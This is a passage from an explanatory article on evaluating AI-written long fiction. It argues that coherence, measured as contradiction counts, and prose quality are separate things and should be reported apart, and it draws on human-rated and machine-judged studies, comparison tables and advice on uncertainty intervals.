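|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NarraWorld | 86 | 84 | 86 | 82 | 94 | 84.50 |
| StructMem | 84 | 81 | 82 | 76 | 92 | 80.50 |
| Full context | 83 | 82 | 88 | 72 | 96 | 80.06 |

The full-context stories were rated highest for world and coherence but lowest overall. If readers had based all their ratings on a general impression, the same method should have come first on everything, so they were at least partly able to separate the criteria.

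Full context's lead on coherence could easily be chance, though. Two readers' ratings of the same story differed by an average of 5.5 points for world and coherence and 9 points for style and creativity. Those figures imply a rough standard error for the difference between two methods of 2.2 points on coherence and 3.6 on style. Full context's 2-point lead over NarraWorld on coherence is less than one standard error, while its 10-point deficit on style is nearly three. The ratings are therefore much stronger evidence that full context's stories were worse written than that they were more coherent.

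The rating also combines coherence with world-building. Readers had to take off points both for contradictions, such as a dead character reappearing, and for "thin, generic world-building". The paper's machine judge scored the two separately, on a larger set of stories by the same methods. Full context scored 92.6 for world-building and NarraWorld 87.5, but their coherence scores were almost the same, at 91.1 and 92.0. If the human readers judged the stories similarly, full context's rating of 88 came from its vivid settings.

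Counting the contradictions in the 15 stories that readers rated for quality could settle this, but nobody has done so. The researchers counted them in stories from 12 other prompts, where human readers confirmed one type of error across all the full-context stories, one across NarraWorld's, and three across those of a third system, Graphiti. NarraWorld and full context therefore look equally consistent on those 12 prompts.

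These counts also needed checking. Across the 36 stories, both readers marked the same type of error in the same story seven times, and in another 11 cases only one reader marked the error. After a coordinator reviewed the disagreements, the final list had only five errors.

*AutoFiction* describes a public platform with 41 AI-generated books, where readers can review a book, comment on chapters and annotate individual paragraphs. According to early feedback, the books have interesting descriptions and concepts but often fail at both long-range coherence and prose, with repeated ideas, distracting details and weak dialogue.

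This is the most natural setting of any of these studies, because people choose what to read and can stop when they like. But the site is openly for AI fiction, and readers tend to mark down writing they think is by an AI. The summary of the feedback also doesn't show whether the same books were both incoherent and badly written. If 20 of the 41 were incoherent and the other 21 badly written, readers would complain about each problem about as often as if 20 books had both.

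The platform collects the data an evaluator would need to compare coherence with quality. A complaint attached to a paragraph is easy to check against the rest of the book, and the platform records reading time, which measures interest independently of ratings. A good study would count the confirmed contradictions in all 41 books and correlate the counts with reading time and reviews.

### Results from machine judges

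The largest set of joint scores comes from Wan and Chen, who compared several methods of writing long stories, using two models. One method rewrites a running summary after every chapter. Their own method keeps a structured record of characters, past events and open plot threads. They also tested StoryWriter and DOME, which are older multi-step systems. Each story got a writing score out of 10 from WritingBench and a count of contradictions per 10,000 words, taken from the last part of the longer stories.

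| Method | Words | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: writing | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: contradictions | GPT-5.6 Luna: writing | GPT-5.6 Luna: contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOME | 10,000 | 4.87 | 16.8 | 6.95 | 11.4 |
| StoryWriter | 10,000 | 7.35 | 11.8 | 8.41 | 7.7 |
| All in one go | 10,000 | 8.71 | 9.3 | 9.23 | 8.0 |
| Running summary | 10,000 | 8.95 | 9.2 | 9.23 | 6.7 |
| Structured record | 10,000 | 9.00 | 6.4 | 9.26 | 6.8 |
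| Running summary | 100,000 | 8.96 | 11.8 | 9.06 | 9.4 |
| Structured record | 100,000 | 9.20 | 7.2 | 9.24 | 7.2 |

With DeepSeek at 10,000 words, the running summary and the structured record got almost the same writing score, 8.95 and 9.00, but the structured record produced 30% fewer contradictions. The writing scores alone would have made the two methods look equally good. At 100,000 words the gap in contradictions was wider, with 11.8 for the running summary and 7.2 for the structured record, which also scored slightly higher on writing.

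Coherence can also improve while writing quality falls. With Luna at 10,000 words, StoryWriter's stories had slightly fewer contradictions than stories written in one go (7.7 versus 8.0), but their writing score was 0.8 points lower.

DOME did badly on both measures with both models, although it ran on a different set of prompts, with 20 instead of 100. A system that fails usually fails on every measure, so including one makes any two measures, such as coherence and quality, look closely related. Across the ten combinations of model and method at 10,000 words, the correlation between writing score and contradictions is −0.96. Leaving out DOME and StoryWriter weakens it to −0.68, which is based on only six averages. An evaluator who wants to know whether two scores measure different things should compare texts that are all reasonably good.

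The same model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, gave both scores, and no human readers took part. The two measures also overlap. The instructions for producing the writing criteria call for criteria that can detect problems with "relevance, coherence, depth, specificity", so part of the writing score may measure coherence. The contradiction count also includes shifts in style and tone. Removing those lowers DeepSeek's totals at 10,000 words from 9.2 to 8.7 for the running summary and from 6.4 to 6.3 for the structured record, so they don't explain the difference between the methods. Both overlaps should make the scores move together, so it is more striking when they don't.

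However, the writing scores may be similar partly because most of this judge's scores are around 9 out of 10. Expert readers might see a clear difference in prose between two methods that it scored 8.95 and 9.00.

Careful instructions can make a judge model's coherence and quality scores more independent. In a separate experiment, Wan and Chen trained a small model to write chapters and used different prompts to judge consistency and quality. The consistency prompt told the judge to ignore repetitive prose, pacing and literary impact, and not to treat lies, dreams or figurative language as contradictions. Using two different models as judges would be better still.

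The fiction company Pageshift scored its own book-writing model on storytelling and on how well it followed its plans. Zierstek and colleagues compared first chapters by this 14-billion-parameter model with chapters by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, general-purpose models that have since been replaced. Language models extracted information from each chapter, and fixed rules then determined whether the chapter passed each of seven tests based on narrative theory. Pageshift's model beat GPT-5.5 on all seven tests and beat both models on four. Its largest relative lead was in leaving important questions open at the end of the first chapter, which it did 32.2% of the time, compared with less than 8% for each of the other two.

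The seven tests measure how a story is set up and told, although the company presents them as tests of writing quality. A chapter could pass all seven in clumsy sentences. Claude's three wins were for keeping a character's goal active, making the opening situation clear and controlling the viewpoint. The first and third are close to coherence, so even on these tests, the model with the more engaging openings didn't have the tightest control.

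Pageshift's model followed its plans less closely over the rest of the book. The score for how well a chapter followed its own plan fell from 73.1% in chapter 1 to 65.4% in chapter 2 and 50.8% in the last chapter scored. Some chapters in between scored as low as 37.2%. Zierstek and colleagues call this insufficient for reliable book-length writing.

Following a plan is only indirect evidence of coherence. A novelist who abandons an outline halfway through can still write a consistent book. But skipping part of a plan can cause contradictions if later plans rely on the missing events. If the plan for chapter 20 has Mara selling the bakery and the chapter leaves this out, chapter 21 may open with her living on the proceeds. Counting contradictions in the finished books would show how often this happens. The storytelling scores also cover only the first chapter, where the model follows its plan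 best, so they can't show whether the storytelling also gets worse in later chapters.

### How to report the two scores

The report should give separate scores for coherence and quality, each with its uncertainty, and never add the two scores together. Wan and Chen follow this rule, keeping consistency and writing quality separate even in their definition of a good story.

An overall score depends on the weights chosen for its ratings, and different weights can reverse a ranking based on the same stories. In the NarraWorld study, the style and creativity rating gets 6/16 of the weight and the world and coherence rating gets 2/16, because the original list of criteria had six items about style and two about the world. With these weights, StructMem narrowly beats full context, 80.50 to 80.06. If all five ratings count equally, full context wins, 84.2 to 83.0.

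Separate scores are also more useful to whoever has to act on them. An editor can fix an inconsistent eye colour in a minute, but fixing flat prose may mean rewriting the book. A combined score of 7 out of 10 doesn't show which repair the text needs.

For a system that wrote 20 novels, the results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Coherence | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Confirmed contradictions per 10,000 words | Blind rating out of 10 |
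| Who measured it | Named checker and version; a person confirmed every report | Six expert readers per book |
| Result | 6.4 | 5.8 |
| 95% interval | 5.1 to 7.7 | 5.2 to 6.4 |
| Known error | Recall of 0.80 on planted errors, so the true figure is probably about 8.0 | Agreement between readers: kappa of 0.41 |
| Also reported | Plot threads dropped; contradictions that damage the plot | General readers' liking |

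The interval shows how much the result might change with 20 other novels by the same system. It doesn't cover the known error from contradictions that the checker missed in all of the novels, so the checker's recall needs its own line.

When comparing two systems, the evaluator should give both the same prompts and calculate the difference for each prompt before averaging. This removes the variation that arises because some prompts lead to more contradictions than others. In DeepSeek's 10,000-word stories, the standard deviation was 4.3 contradictions per 10,000 words with the running summary and 3.3 with the structured record. Treating the two sets of 100 stories as unrelated would give the difference between their averages a standard error of 0.54. Pairing the stories by prompt reduced it to about 0.43, roughly the same improvement as having 50% more stories.

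The same comparison shows how to report that two systems are equally good at something. The difference in contradictions was −2.78 (95% interval −3.65 to −1.95), and the difference in writing score was +0.05 (95% interval −0.05 to +0.15). Giving the interval for the writing score is more informative than reporting "no significant difference", because a small study can miss a difference of any size. This interval means that the structured record lowers this judge's writing score by at most about 0.05 points.

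If one system is better on one score and at least as good on the other, it is reasonable to call it better. If each system is better on one score, the evaluator should report that and leave the choice to the person who needs the novels. Someone who has to produce a single ranking can set a limit on contradictions, drop every system above it and rank the rest by quality. The limit is a matter of judgment, but readers can see it and disagree with it.

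A system's averages don't show how much its books vary, so it helps to plot each novel as a point, with contradictions on one axis and quality on the other. Two systems could both average 6.4 contradictions and a quality score of 5.8, even if one wrote 20 similar novels and the other wrote ten good, consistent novels and ten bad ones full of contradictions. A publisher who can pick the best ten would much rather have the second system.
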